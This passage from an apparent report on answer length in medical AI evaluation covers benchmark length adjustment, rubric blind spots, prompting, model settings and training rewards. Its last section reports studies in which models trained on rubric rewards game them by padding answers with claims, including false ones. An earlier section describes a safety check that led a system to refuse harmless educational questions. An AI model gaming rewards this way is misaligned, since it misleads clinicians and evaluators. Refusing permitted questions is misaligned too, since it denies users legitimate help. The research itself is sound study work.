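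The changes are larger when the models come from different companies. NAVER compared KMed-31B with the original Gemma model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, all with thinking turned off. NAVER used a different grader from OpenAI's, so these scores can be compared with one another but not with those above.

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
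|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

KMed-31B has the best raw score on HealthBench Hard, ahead of two much larger commercial models, but comes third of four after adjustment for length. The adjustment formula implies that its answers averaged about 4,100 characters and Sol's about 1,700. Adjustment reduces KMed-31B's improvement over Gemma from 19 points to less than seven. Sol and Opus 5 have nearly identical raw scores on the same test but are nine points apart after adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 leads by more than five points before adjustment and trails Sol by about one afterwards. Opus 5's answers on that test must have averaged about 5,500 characters, or more than 800 words.

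A team choosing a model could therefore pick KMed-31B, Sol or Opus 5 depending on which score column it read. If there is no adjusted score, the team should at least look for the average answer length, because a model with a raw score of 68 at 5,500 characters is quite different from one with 62 at 3,100. If the developer reports neither, the team can run a few dozen of its own questions and count the characters in the answers.

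### What happens when a model is told to write more

Setting a fair penalty requires an estimate of how many points extra text earns. Zhao and colleagues estimated this with an experiment modelled on the one behind HealthBench Professional. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max the same 406 cases under three instructions. One was "Please interpret the report concisely but completely", one simply asked for an interpretation, and one asked for a detailed interpretation. Of the cases, 284 had an explicit clinical question and 122 were real laboratory reports.

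The instructions lengthened DeepSeek's median answer from about 505 characters to 1,905 and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519. Scores rose too. The researchers fitted a line through the three conditions for each model and each type of case.

| Type of case | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit clinical question | 7.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real laboratory report | 5.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.71 × 10⁻⁵ |

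These slopes show how much the score rose per character, where 1 is a perfect score. They average 5.75 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2.9 points per 500 characters on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's rate for HealthBench is similar, at 2.99, but this is probably a coincidence because Med Evidence Bench is in Chinese, and a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter.

The instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how much. A model told to be detailed may calculate a risk score, name a guideline or recommend a follow-up test, and each of these may match a criterion. The slope therefore combines the value of that content with any effect of length itself.

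Some evidence suggests that content accounts for most of the effect of length on scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, RubricRobustness, reversing the meaning of a sentence changed HealthBench scores strongly, while adding irrelevant text changed them far less. If graders simply rewarded length, irrelevant text should have raised scores more. The advantage of long answers therefore seems to come more from extra chances to earn points than from graders favoring length.

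The penalty per character is set to the average score gained per extra character when models were told to write more. Adding text of average value therefore leaves an answer's adjusted score roughly unchanged, while better text raises it and padding lowers it. The adjustment doesn't measure how many of an answer's words were surplus.

Zhao and colleagues then applied their average slope to all ten models. For each type of case, they set the reference length at the median length of the models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for explicit questions and 1,730 for laboratory reports. The ranking on laboratory reports did not change. On explicit questions, Baichuan-M4 stayed first, Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second, and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second. Because the slope came from only two models, the researchers call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and do not regard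 them as free of the influence of length.

The rankings on Med Evidence Bench were much steadier than those on HealthBench Hard. One likely reason is that KMed-31B's answers were more than twice as long as Sol's. Length adjustment has little effect when the models' answers are similar in length.

### Errors that no criterion names

The ultrasound in the cystitis answer lost no points because no rubric criterion covered it. Farrow and colleagues show that medical errors can escape penalty for the same reason. They had OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, answer questions from three benchmarks, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one known error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented evidence and diagnoses that the facts did not support.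 The researchers scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and grader.

Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, in which the answer with the error got the same score as the original. Sometimes the answer with the error scored higher. The researchers measured how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half a win, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench did best of the three, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5.

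One likely reason for the difference is the number of criteria. The HealthBench questions in the study had an average of 11.45 criteria each, and the HealthBench Professional questions had 2.16. With only two criteria, a rubric doesn't assess most of what an answer contains. OpenAI advises preferring HealthBench Professional, which may be the better test for ranking the strongest models but the worse one for detecting a specific mistake.

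On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher on the rubric in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needed care, because a physician can foresee those mistakes. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the least well detected, even though the clinicians agreed that they could change a patient's care. Adjusting for length can't help with these errors, since changing 5 mg to 500 mg, for example, adds only two characters.

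Two of the error types resemble off-scope tangents. An "additional diagnosis" introduces a condition that would need further testing to support it, and "over-triage" sends a patient for urgent care that they don't need. The clinical reviewers often disagreed about whether these errors changed management. They tended to see an additional diagnosis as adding to the patient's pathway without changing the main plan, and most thought over-triage was unlikely to cause harm. If the physicians who write rubrics take the same view, they have little reason to give such additions negative points, even though an extra step in the pathway may well be an unnecessary test.

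A better grader would not solve this. When Farrow and colleagues had two other models regrade some of the HealthBench answers, ties were still the most common outcome. Zhao and colleagues' automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of judgments about laboratory cases, while individual physicians agreed with their colleagues on about 92%. Such a grader applies the criteria about as well as a doctor, but it cannot deduct points for a mistake that the criteria leave out.

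More specific criteria help. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics, then removed every criterion that checked a particular fact. On the hardest pairs, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. In a general-purpose rubric, broad criteria such as relevance and completeness did little to distinguish the two answers. The test concerned false statements, not irrelevant ones, so a relevance criterion might work better against tangents. Even so, a grader using "Stays relevant to the question" has to decide what counts as relevant, which a specific criterion such as "Advises imaging without a reason" makes unnecessary.

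The researchers also tried adding a criterion for each known type of error. These criteria caught 86.4% of the over-triage errors and 90.6% of the invented evidence, but they also led the grader to flag real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The researchers note that this approach only works for errors that somebody has already thought of. That is less of a drawback for surplus text, which takes far fewer forms than false statements do. The same few criteria, covering unrequested tests, leaked working and repeated conclusions, could go into every rubric.

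Checking claims against a web search is another option. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, a search-based checker flagged the planted error as unsupported in about 78% of cases. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were right. A search would be of little use against tangents, because it can confirm that ultrasound detects kidney stones even if the woman with cystitis doesn't need an ultrasound.

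### Objections to the adjustment

The 2,000-character reference point looks arbitrary, but it hardly matters for ranking models. Moving it to 3,000 would raise every adjusted score on HealthBench Professional by 2.94 points without changing the order of the models or the gaps between them. The choice matters only to someone who reads the adjusted score as an absolute grade or takes 2,000 characters as a target. It would be a poor target, since doctors in the cataract study described earlier answered patients' questions in an average of 90 characters. Zhao and colleagues' alternative, the median length of the models' own answers, at least reflects the task, but it would rise if all the models became wordier.

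The bonus for short answers is a more serious problem. On HealthBench Hard, an answer can gain up to 15.7 points by being short. As written, the formula would give those points to a blank answer, provided it triggered no negative criteria. NAVER also trained an experimental model that scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment and 3.82 after it, because its answers averaged roughly 8,700 characters. By this measure, patients would be better off with no answer than with one from that model, which seems implausible.

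The raw score limits the incentive to cut content that the rubric covers. A model that left out the dose in the cystitis answer would save a few dozen characters, worth about a tenth of a point on HealthBench Professional, and lose 35 points on the invented rubric. The bonus becomes dangerous when no criterion covers the omitted content, such as a warning the physician didn't think of, because the shorter answer then scores slightly higher with no penalty for the omission.

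A team could keep the penalty for long answers and drop the bonus for short ones. Applying only the penalty to the average lengths on HealthBench would give Astra 56.9 and Terra 57.0, so Astra's published lead there depends on the bonus. This calculation is approximate because some of each model's answers are over 2,000 characters and others are under. As a different safeguard, Zhao and colleagues give an answer a score of zero for a case if it contains any of the dangerous errors listed for that case, however brief the answer is.

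Using one rate for every question is also hard to defend. OpenAI's rates for its benchmarks range from 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus to 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. If the value of extra text varies that much between sets of questions, it must also vary within a set. A complicated case leaves much more room for useful additions than a request for a dose. The value also varies by model. On explicit questions, DeepSeek gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen.

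A fixed length penalty may be too harsh for one question and too lenient for another but still fair on average, because every model answers the same questions. Readers can check how much a ranking depends on the penalty rate by dividing the gap between two models' raw scores by their difference in length, which gives the rate at which the models would tie.

| Change in ranking | Rate at which the models tie | Rate used |
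|---|---|---|
| Sol overtakes KMed-31B on HealthBench Hard | 0.7 | 3.92 |
| Astra overtakes Terra on HealthBench | 1.7 | 2.99 |
| Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional | 1.2 | 1.47 |

Sol would beat KMed-31B even if the true rate were a fifth of the one OpenAI uses, but a rate only about 20% below OpenAI's would put Opus 5 ahead of Sol. Zhao and colleagues' four slopes differ so much that a team should treat Sol and Opus 5 as roughly equal on HealthBench Professional and choose between them on other grounds.

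The last objection is that the formula counts characters regardless of content. In the apixaban example, the 136-character sentence warning against ibuprofen lowers the HealthBench Professional score by 0.4 points. A sentence of the same length about back scans lowers it by the same amount, even though it could lead to a pointless test, while the ibuprofen warning could prevent a fatal bleed.

The rubric is supposed to make that distinction. If a physician has given the warning 10 points out of 20, it earns 50 points on the 100-point scale, far more than the 0.4 points it loses. But this works only for warnings that the rubric's author expected. A good warning that the author missed earns nothing and still loses 0.4 points, just as the scan does. Farrow and colleagues' results suggest that rubric authors miss a great deal.

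No single rate can fix this, because the problem is what the rubric leaves out. A team that wants to control surplus text should add negative criteria such as "Recommends a test or referral that nothing in the question calls for" and "Includes working notes or changes of mind". It should also add positive criteria for the warnings each question requires, so that a model can't score well by saying less. The efficiency scale in Jiang and colleagues' rubric could cover repetition, which is harder to define in a yes-or-no criterion. Before relying on the new criteria, the team should test them on answers that clinicians have already approved, to see how often they penalise appropriate sentences.

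It also helps to report separately the number of unrequested tests, the number of instances of leaked reasoning, the share of required warnings included and the average length, because a developer can act on each of them. A total score of 70 could come from a model that omits warnings or from one that orders needless scans, and those problems need nearly opposite fixes.

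## Controlling answers with instructions, settings and editing steps

A team that builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but the team can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and change the model's settings almost as quickly. With more work, the team can add an editing step or redesign how answers appear on screen.

### Instructions that name what to keep

The instruction "be concise" doesn't specify what to cut. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers, warns that such broad rules can make answers too brief. It suggests specifying what a short answer must keep and what to cut first. In its example, the model keeps required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and first cuts introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background.

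A medical prompt can be more specific. The untested example below would suit a service that answers doctors' questions about urinary infections, such as the earlier question about cystitis.

> 1. The reader is a doctor in Europe who follows the European Association of Urology guideline.
> 2. Answer the question in the first sentence.
> 3. For any drug you recommend, give the name, form, dose, route, frequency and duration.
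> 4. If a fact in the message makes serious harm more likely, include a warning and say what to do instead, even if the doctor did not ask. Put the warning first if it changes the answer. If the answer depends on a fact the doctor has not given, state the condition or ask.
> 5. Leave out tests, referrals and other diagnoses unless the doctor asks about them or line 4 requires them. Do not restate the question or repeat the answer.
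> 6. Most answers need one to three sentences. Write more if lines 3 and 4 require it.

Line 1 names the reader and the guideline, so the model need not guess between the European and English treatment durations or include both. Naming a guideline does not guarantee that the model will recall the current edition, so the team should also supply the relevant passages with each question. The instructions for a patient service would name a different reader and ask for plain words.

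Line 2 lets the doctor stop reading as soon as she has what she needs. OpenAI recommends similar wording for GPT-6 Astra, which tends to give detailed, heavily formatted replies.

Line 3 lists the content that must survive any shortening. It includes the drug's form because the dosing of nitrofurantoin depends on it.

Line 4 is meant to keep warnings from being cut, such as a warning about a possible serious infection if the woman has a fever and flank pain, or about the guideline's kidney limit if the doctor has not mentioned kidney function.

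Teams that borrow wording from general-purpose prompts need this line most. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide includes a sample instruction that bans unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks, to stop the model from pausing needlessly during a task. In a medical product, the same instruction could suppress the warning about ibuprofen for a patient on apixaban. Anthropic's sample wording for Claude Opus 5, "keep disclaimers and caveats short", is safer because it still allows the warning.

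Line 5 would remove the ultrasound and the closing summary from the bad cystitis answer. Its exception keeps the model from omitting an urgent referral along with the unnecessary ones. No line forbids working notes, because leaked reasoning should first be fixed through the parser and the choice of mode.

Line 6 sets a maximum length but no minimum, because a complete answer may be one sentence long. Three sentences would be too few for a service that also explains test results, so a team that handles varied questions needs a separate length range for each kind of question.

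A length limit can reduce the quality of answers even when it allows exceptions. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers then ran broader tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after adding it.

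The 3% does not carry over to medicine because the work was coding and the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. But the incident shows that a team's usual tests can miss what a length limit removes.

In a sample of OpenAI's tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. The company advises developers to state each rule once and to remove instructions one group at a time, rerunning the same tests after each removal. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than earlier models but is also more sensitive to contradictions, so lines 5 and 6 of the sample prompt state which other lines override them.

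A prompt that works on one model may also fail on its successor. GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, so an instruction to be brief that was written for GPT-5.5 might make GPT-5.6's answers too short. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by contrast, writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Many older prompts include a line such as "think step by step". In a medical answer, this line encourages the model to show its reasoning to the reader, and it may not make the answer more accurate.

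*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which ran 95 models on 87 tasks. The tasks used real clinical text in nine languages, including health records, case reports and online consultations, and included classifying a diagnosis, extracting details from notes and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once with a prompt asking for the answer without any explanation and once with a prompt asking for a detailed step-by-step analysis before the result. The researchers scored only the final answer in both cases.

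Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of 95 models (86.3%). The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points on a 100-point scale. The strongest fifth of the models lost an average of 5.8% of their score, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. When the researchers tried four more versions of the prompts with and without this request on four of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores every time.

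The loss was larger when the written reasoning was longer. For GPT-4o, it grew from roughly 5 percentage points in the tenth of cases with the shortest reasoning to roughly 15 in the tenth with the longest. Harder cases often had longer reasoning, but scores for the answer-only prompt fell much less on the same cases. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, all of which are common in clinical notes. A physician who reviewed the reasoning also found past conditions described as current.

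It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The newest models in the study were from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, and it included no version of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini 3. Stronger models lost less, which suggests the effect may have shrunk since. Three of the most recent Qwen models without a thinking mode improved by 1.7% to 6.3%.

The tasks also differed from a chatbot's work. Many had a single correct label. For question answering and summaries, the researchers measured how many words and phrases the output shared with a reference text, so a model could lose points by rephrasing a correct answer.

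DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace whatever the prompt says, so the second prompt made it write out steps in addition to its usual thinking. It lost 4.9% with that prompt, but this result isn't evidence against thinking modes either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* now advises developers to give such models a clear goal and firm constraints without spelling out every step. For a medical chatbot, the safest course is to delete the step-by-step instruction, let the model reason in its separate trace and check that accuracy holds.

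### Effort, verbosity and token limits

Developers can also change a model's responses through settings sent with each request. Three of these are easy to confuse because they can all reduce the number of tokens.

| Setting | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Guides how much the model thinks | Reliably shorten the answer |
| Verbosity | Sets the default level of detail in the answer | Specify which details must stay |
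| Token limit | Stops the output at a fixed point | Make the model plan a shorter answer |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer effort levels up to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the setting applies to every token a model writes, including the answer. But effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and lowering it does not reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tells developers to control length through the prompt instead.

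OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. It recommends using this setting to control the default level of detail and putting any required content in the prompt. For the cystitis service, a team could set verbosity to low and keep lines 3 and 4 of the sample prompt, which name the details that this setting might otherwise remove.

Lowering effort is still useful for speed, and it is probably a better first choice than turning thinking off, because much more reasoning leaked in PatternEval's non-thinking modes. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so lowering effort is the main way to reduce it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lets developers turn thinking off, except at the two highest effort levels.

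But less thinking can also make answers worse. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, after tests showed that medium effort gave slightly weaker results with much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change a month later.

Long reasoning does not show that a model's answer is good. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. It also compared token use on correct and incorrect answers in a sample of reasoning models of different sizes and from different companies. These models typically wrote more tokens on the questions they got wrong.

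More thinking did not seem to cause the errors. Warner and colleagues also ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and higher effort improved results on almost every benchmark. They conclude that difficult questions, or ones the model can't answer, lead to longer attempts.

Comparing different models gives no better reason to trust long reasoning. GLM 4.7, an open model, performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2 on the questions that software could mark, but wrote more than five times as many tokens. A team could reasonably send a reply for human review when its reasoning trace is much longer than usual for that model, but would have to find its own threshold. The team should not present a long thinking time to users as evidence of care.

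The link between difficulty and length also makes strict token limits risky. According to OpenAI, reasoning counts towards the limit and can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so harder questions may leave less room for the answer. Even with a limit of 32,000 tokens, one model tested by Warner and colleagues ran out on 13% of its attempts, although most models rarely did.

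Suppose a team sets the limit at 1,000 tokens to keep answers short, and the model uses 960 of them on reasoning. The remaining 40 might be enough for "First-line treatment is nitrofurantoin monohydrate/macrocrystals, 100 mg by mouth twice daily for 5 days." The next sentence, "Do not use it if the filtration rate is below 30", would be cut off. Warnings are especially likely to be lost because models often put them after the main advice.

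Unlike a cut in the middle of a word, this one falls at the end of a sentence, so the answer looks complete and the doctor would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The limit should therefore be high enough that normal answers never reach it, and the application should reject any output that the service marks as incomplete. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens when Claude Opus 5 runs at its two highest effort levels. A limit that high protects against runaway output and costs, while the prompt controls the length of the answer.

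### Drafting first and trimming afterwards

A team can have a model write a full draft and then shorten it in a separate step, instead of asking for a short answer directly. The extra step takes time and money, but the system can then compare the two versions.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system of this kind, which the company TietAI built on Google's Gemini models. One component gathers evidence with 14 tools, including literature searches and a drug-safety check. A router then passes the case to a reasoner for gastroenterology, ophthalmology, neurology or general medicine. Another component turns the reasoner's notes into an answer, and a verifier checks the answer's safety and format.

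In an earlier version of the system, answers to the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters. The developers then told the writing component to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the verifier to trim anything over 3,000. Under the rule "Cut verbosity, never content", both could remove filler, preambles and headings above a single sentence, but had to keep drug names and doses, thresholds, time windows, red flags (signs of a dangerous condition) and possible diagnoses.

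The developers chose the target after looking at how scores varied with length in their own results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Length of answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Below 2,000 characters | 0.47 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 characters | 0.68 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.71 |

Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the low scores of the shortest answers to missing facts. We can't tell from the figures whether length made the difference, because each row covers different questions. Some questions are designed to make the model fail, and a model that wrongly refuses one writes a short answer and scores badly. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge may also have little to write. The developers traced 62.8% of the answers that scored zero to gaps in the model's knowledge, which writing more would not have fixed.

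Questions also differ in how long a complete answer needs to be. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare short and long answers that address the same questions and contain the same useful content.

A comparison of the system before and after the new rules is more informative, because both versions answered the same questions.

| | Before the length rules | After the length rules |
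|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4,383 characters | 2,789 characters |
| Score from GPT-5.4 as grader | 0.6166 | 0.6272 |
| Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | 0.6771 | 0.6585 |

The rules shortened answers by more than a third, but the two graders' scores conflicted on whether this helped. The GPT-5.4 score includes HealthBench Professional's length adjustment. The developers estimate that shorter answers reduced the length penalty by about 0.047. The score rose by only 0.011, so the answers seem to have lost about 0.036 in rubric score, or 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

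Cruz and Rey-Blanco read the results more favourably, arguing that the cap preserved the clinical details and citing a slight fall in the number of answers scoring zero, from 83 to 80. But an answer could lose a dose or a red flag without falling to zero. Both changes in score are also smaller than the statistical uncertainty of a single result, about 0.023, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the trimmed answers were better. It does show that a pipeline can cut a lot of text while losing fairly few rubric points.

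The loss would not be surprising, because the doctors in the cataract study found it hard to condense drafts through instructions, and McCoy and colleagues' models dropped many important items when the researchers cut their lists. A rule never to remove content works only if the model can identify which words are content. A team can make this easier by having the model list the drugs, doses, limits, warnings and next steps in the draft before trimming it. Software or a second model can then check the final answer against the list and restore anything missing.

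The editing model can also add words. When the developers tried a stronger Gemini model as the verifier, it hedged where the rubric required an explicit recommendation. Instructions to add warnings need limits, as do instructions to remove them. One safety check adds warnings to prescriptions, discharge instructions and similar documents, or blocks them if they are dangerous. When the developers applied it to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its score on a 50-case trial fell by 13.8 percentage points.

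A product team should set a maximum length for each type of question and allow shorter answers that include everything on the list. It should not copy the target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which the developers set for a benchmark that consists of demanding questions from clinicians and penalizes long answers. For a simple dosing question, a minimum of 2,000 characters would produce the padding that the editing step is supposed to remove.

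### Short answers with detail on request

A layered answer gives the reader a short, complete reply and puts further detail behind a button or link. For the cystitis question, the first layer would contain the one-sentence recommendation, and the buttons might be labelled "Other first-line drugs" and "Guideline source". This could better serve both doctors who want only the dose and those who want to check the evidence.

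No published trial appears to have tested whether layered medical answers save time or help readers find the key point. Evidence from products is limited. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system turns citation markers into interactive source cards, so references need not interrupt the answer. They did not measure whether clinicians opened the cards or made better decisions with them.

In tests of a fixed layout, the system answered short requests that seemed to call for a clinical document with a template, which had brackets for missing details, and a separate decision-support section. A 50-case trial suggested that this improved the score by 3.4 percentage points, but on all 525 cases the score fell by 2.5 points with Gemini as the grader and 2.7 with GPT-5.4.

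| Specialty | Cases | Change in score (Gemini as grader) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 17 | +22.3 points |
| Anaesthesia | 22 | +13.0 points |
| Emergency medicine | 16 | +12.3 points |
| Orthopaedics | 24 | −15.7 points |
| Primary care | 7 | −18.9 points |
| Rheumatology | 8 | −22.0 points |

These figures are rough because there were so few cases per specialty. The developers concluded that the template suited procedural work but that the system had also wrongly applied it to advice, counselling and questions about possible diagnoses. They did not test putting the short answer first, but their findings are a good reason to choose the layout by the type of question instead of using one template for everything.

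Until someone runs a proper trial, safety has to determine what goes into each layer. The first layer must be safe on its own, because many readers won't open the second. For the patient on apixaban, the whole earlier sample answer belongs in the first layer, and exercises for back pain can go behind a button. If a closed panel has a label such as "Important safety information", the team has probably put something in the wrong layer.

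The model can write the second layer in advance or when the reader asks for it. Text written in advance opens immediately, and the system can check both layers together. Writing on request avoids producing paragraphs that nobody reads, but the new text may contradict the first answer, for example by recommending a different duration. The system should therefore give the model its first answer along with the follow-up request, and check the new text for conflicts before displaying it.

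Layers can also disappear when an answer leaves the application. A doctor might copy only the visible text into a patient's record, and a printout or text message has no buttons to open the other layers. If a service sends answers through several channels, the first layer has to make sense as a complete answer in each.

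## Why training produces long answers and how to change it

Prompts, settings and editing steps correct habits a model already has. Many of these come from the later stages of training, when a developer has the model write answers, gives each one a score called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If longer answers tend to earn higher rewards, the model will write longer answers, whether or not readers want them. A team that adapts an open model or trains its own can change the reward.

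### What raters prefer

Many rewards come from preference data. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. If raters usually pick the longer answer, the reward model can learn to favour length itself.

Researchers have known about length bias in reward models and automatic judges for several years. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training rewards, cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), Singhal and colleagues (2024) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) for the original evidence. Dubois and colleagues also proposed correcting for the bias with a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers.

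More recent judge models do not always favour longer answers. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of training for open-ended medical questions, a judge model compared answers that had tied on their rubric scores. It reached a preference in 120 comparisons, and the longer answer won half of them.

Physicians can disagree sharply about exhaustive answers. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise on hospital patients. Its answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of blind comparisons, but two family physicians did so in only 48%. The answers differed in content as well as length, so length may not explain the gap. Still, a reward model trained on the surgeons' choices would probably push a chatbot towards longer answers than one trained on the family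 physicians' choices.

### Rewards for each point covered

When a developer uses a rubric score as a training reward, the model learns to produce whatever earns points, and most points are for including something. This happens even though rubrics were supposed to be harder to game than a general impression of quality, because each criterion is explicit.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues classified the rubric criteria for 500 prompts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a statement to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. For HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

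They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with such rubrics. Three leading models compared its answers with the untrained model's. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Its answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

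The grader in that experiment was fairly accurate. A weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, made the problem worse by giving credit that all three stronger judges rejected. By the end of medical training, such credit made up 65% of what the model had newly earned. About a fifth of all the grading errors came from accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic, which rewards padding even more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in Qwen3-4B. Training on the sum of rubric points raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, for whether the response gets the main decision right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that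 the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points. Neither effect was larger than noise, since a harmless rewording also moved the reward by about one point. A team could run the same check on its own rubric in a day or so before training.

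### The value of an optional paragraph

Suppose a model has written a complete answer and could add a 600-character paragraph on side effects. The model can't see the rubric, but there is a 30% chance that a criterion covers this content. The criterion would be worth 2 of the rubric's 20 positive points, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. On average, the paragraph earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

Adding 600 characters to an answer is always worthwhile without a length penalty, but with one it is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for those characters. The table uses two of OpenAI's scoring rates as example penalties, for answers already past the length at which the penalty starts.

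| Added paragraph (600 characters) | No penalty | 1.47 points per 500 characters | 3.92 points per 500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional content, 30% chance of a criterion | +3.0 | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Content the question clearly requires, 95% chance | +9.5 | +7.7 | +4.8 |
| A warning that no criterion mentions | 0 | −1.8 | −4.7 |

The optional paragraph stops raising the score when the length penalty reaches 2.5 points per 500 characters. The lower rate would leave the habit of adding it in place, while the higher rate would discourage it and still reward the required content. As the last row shows, a model could also raise its score by cutting a warning that the rubric's author forgot to include, a danger already seen in length-adjusted scores.

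Most of the studies in this section used a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers, often eight, to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If answers with the extra paragraph score three points higher on average, the model will gradually write more such paragraphs, without needing to work out that they raise the score. Five of them, each on a different topic, would add an expected 15 points and 3,000 characters.

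### Rewards for correct answers alone

Some developers avoid rubrics and reward only a correct final result, such as the right option in an exam question. This removes the incentive to add content, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether it is one sentence or a page of self-correction.

Wang and colleagues, who built the PatternEval benchmark, trained two models this way and tested them in non-thinking mode. Accuracy rose by one to two points, but the share of answers with leaked reasoning, repetition, contradictions or empty analysis also rose, from 44.2% to 51.6% in the smaller model and from 36.8% to 44.3% in the larger one. Writing out their reasoning probably helped the models reach the right result, and the reward did not discourage them from leaving it in the answer.

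Training can also make answers shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on questions about sound recordings and rewarded only for the outcome wrote less and less, until its responses were almost empty. Whether such a reward lengthens or shortens answers seems to depend on whether writing more helps the model get the result right.

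### Putting a price on length

The most direct remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward:

reward = rubric score − rate × (characters above the limit)

Answers under the limit receive neither a penalty nor a bonus for length, so training does not push the model to shorten them further. Like limits in a prompt, this limit should depend on the type of question.

In the audio study, responses trained without a length penalty grew longer and less stable until their length increased uncontrollably, with no matching gain in correctness. Adding the penalty, along with rubric scores for the reasoning, kept length within a narrow range.

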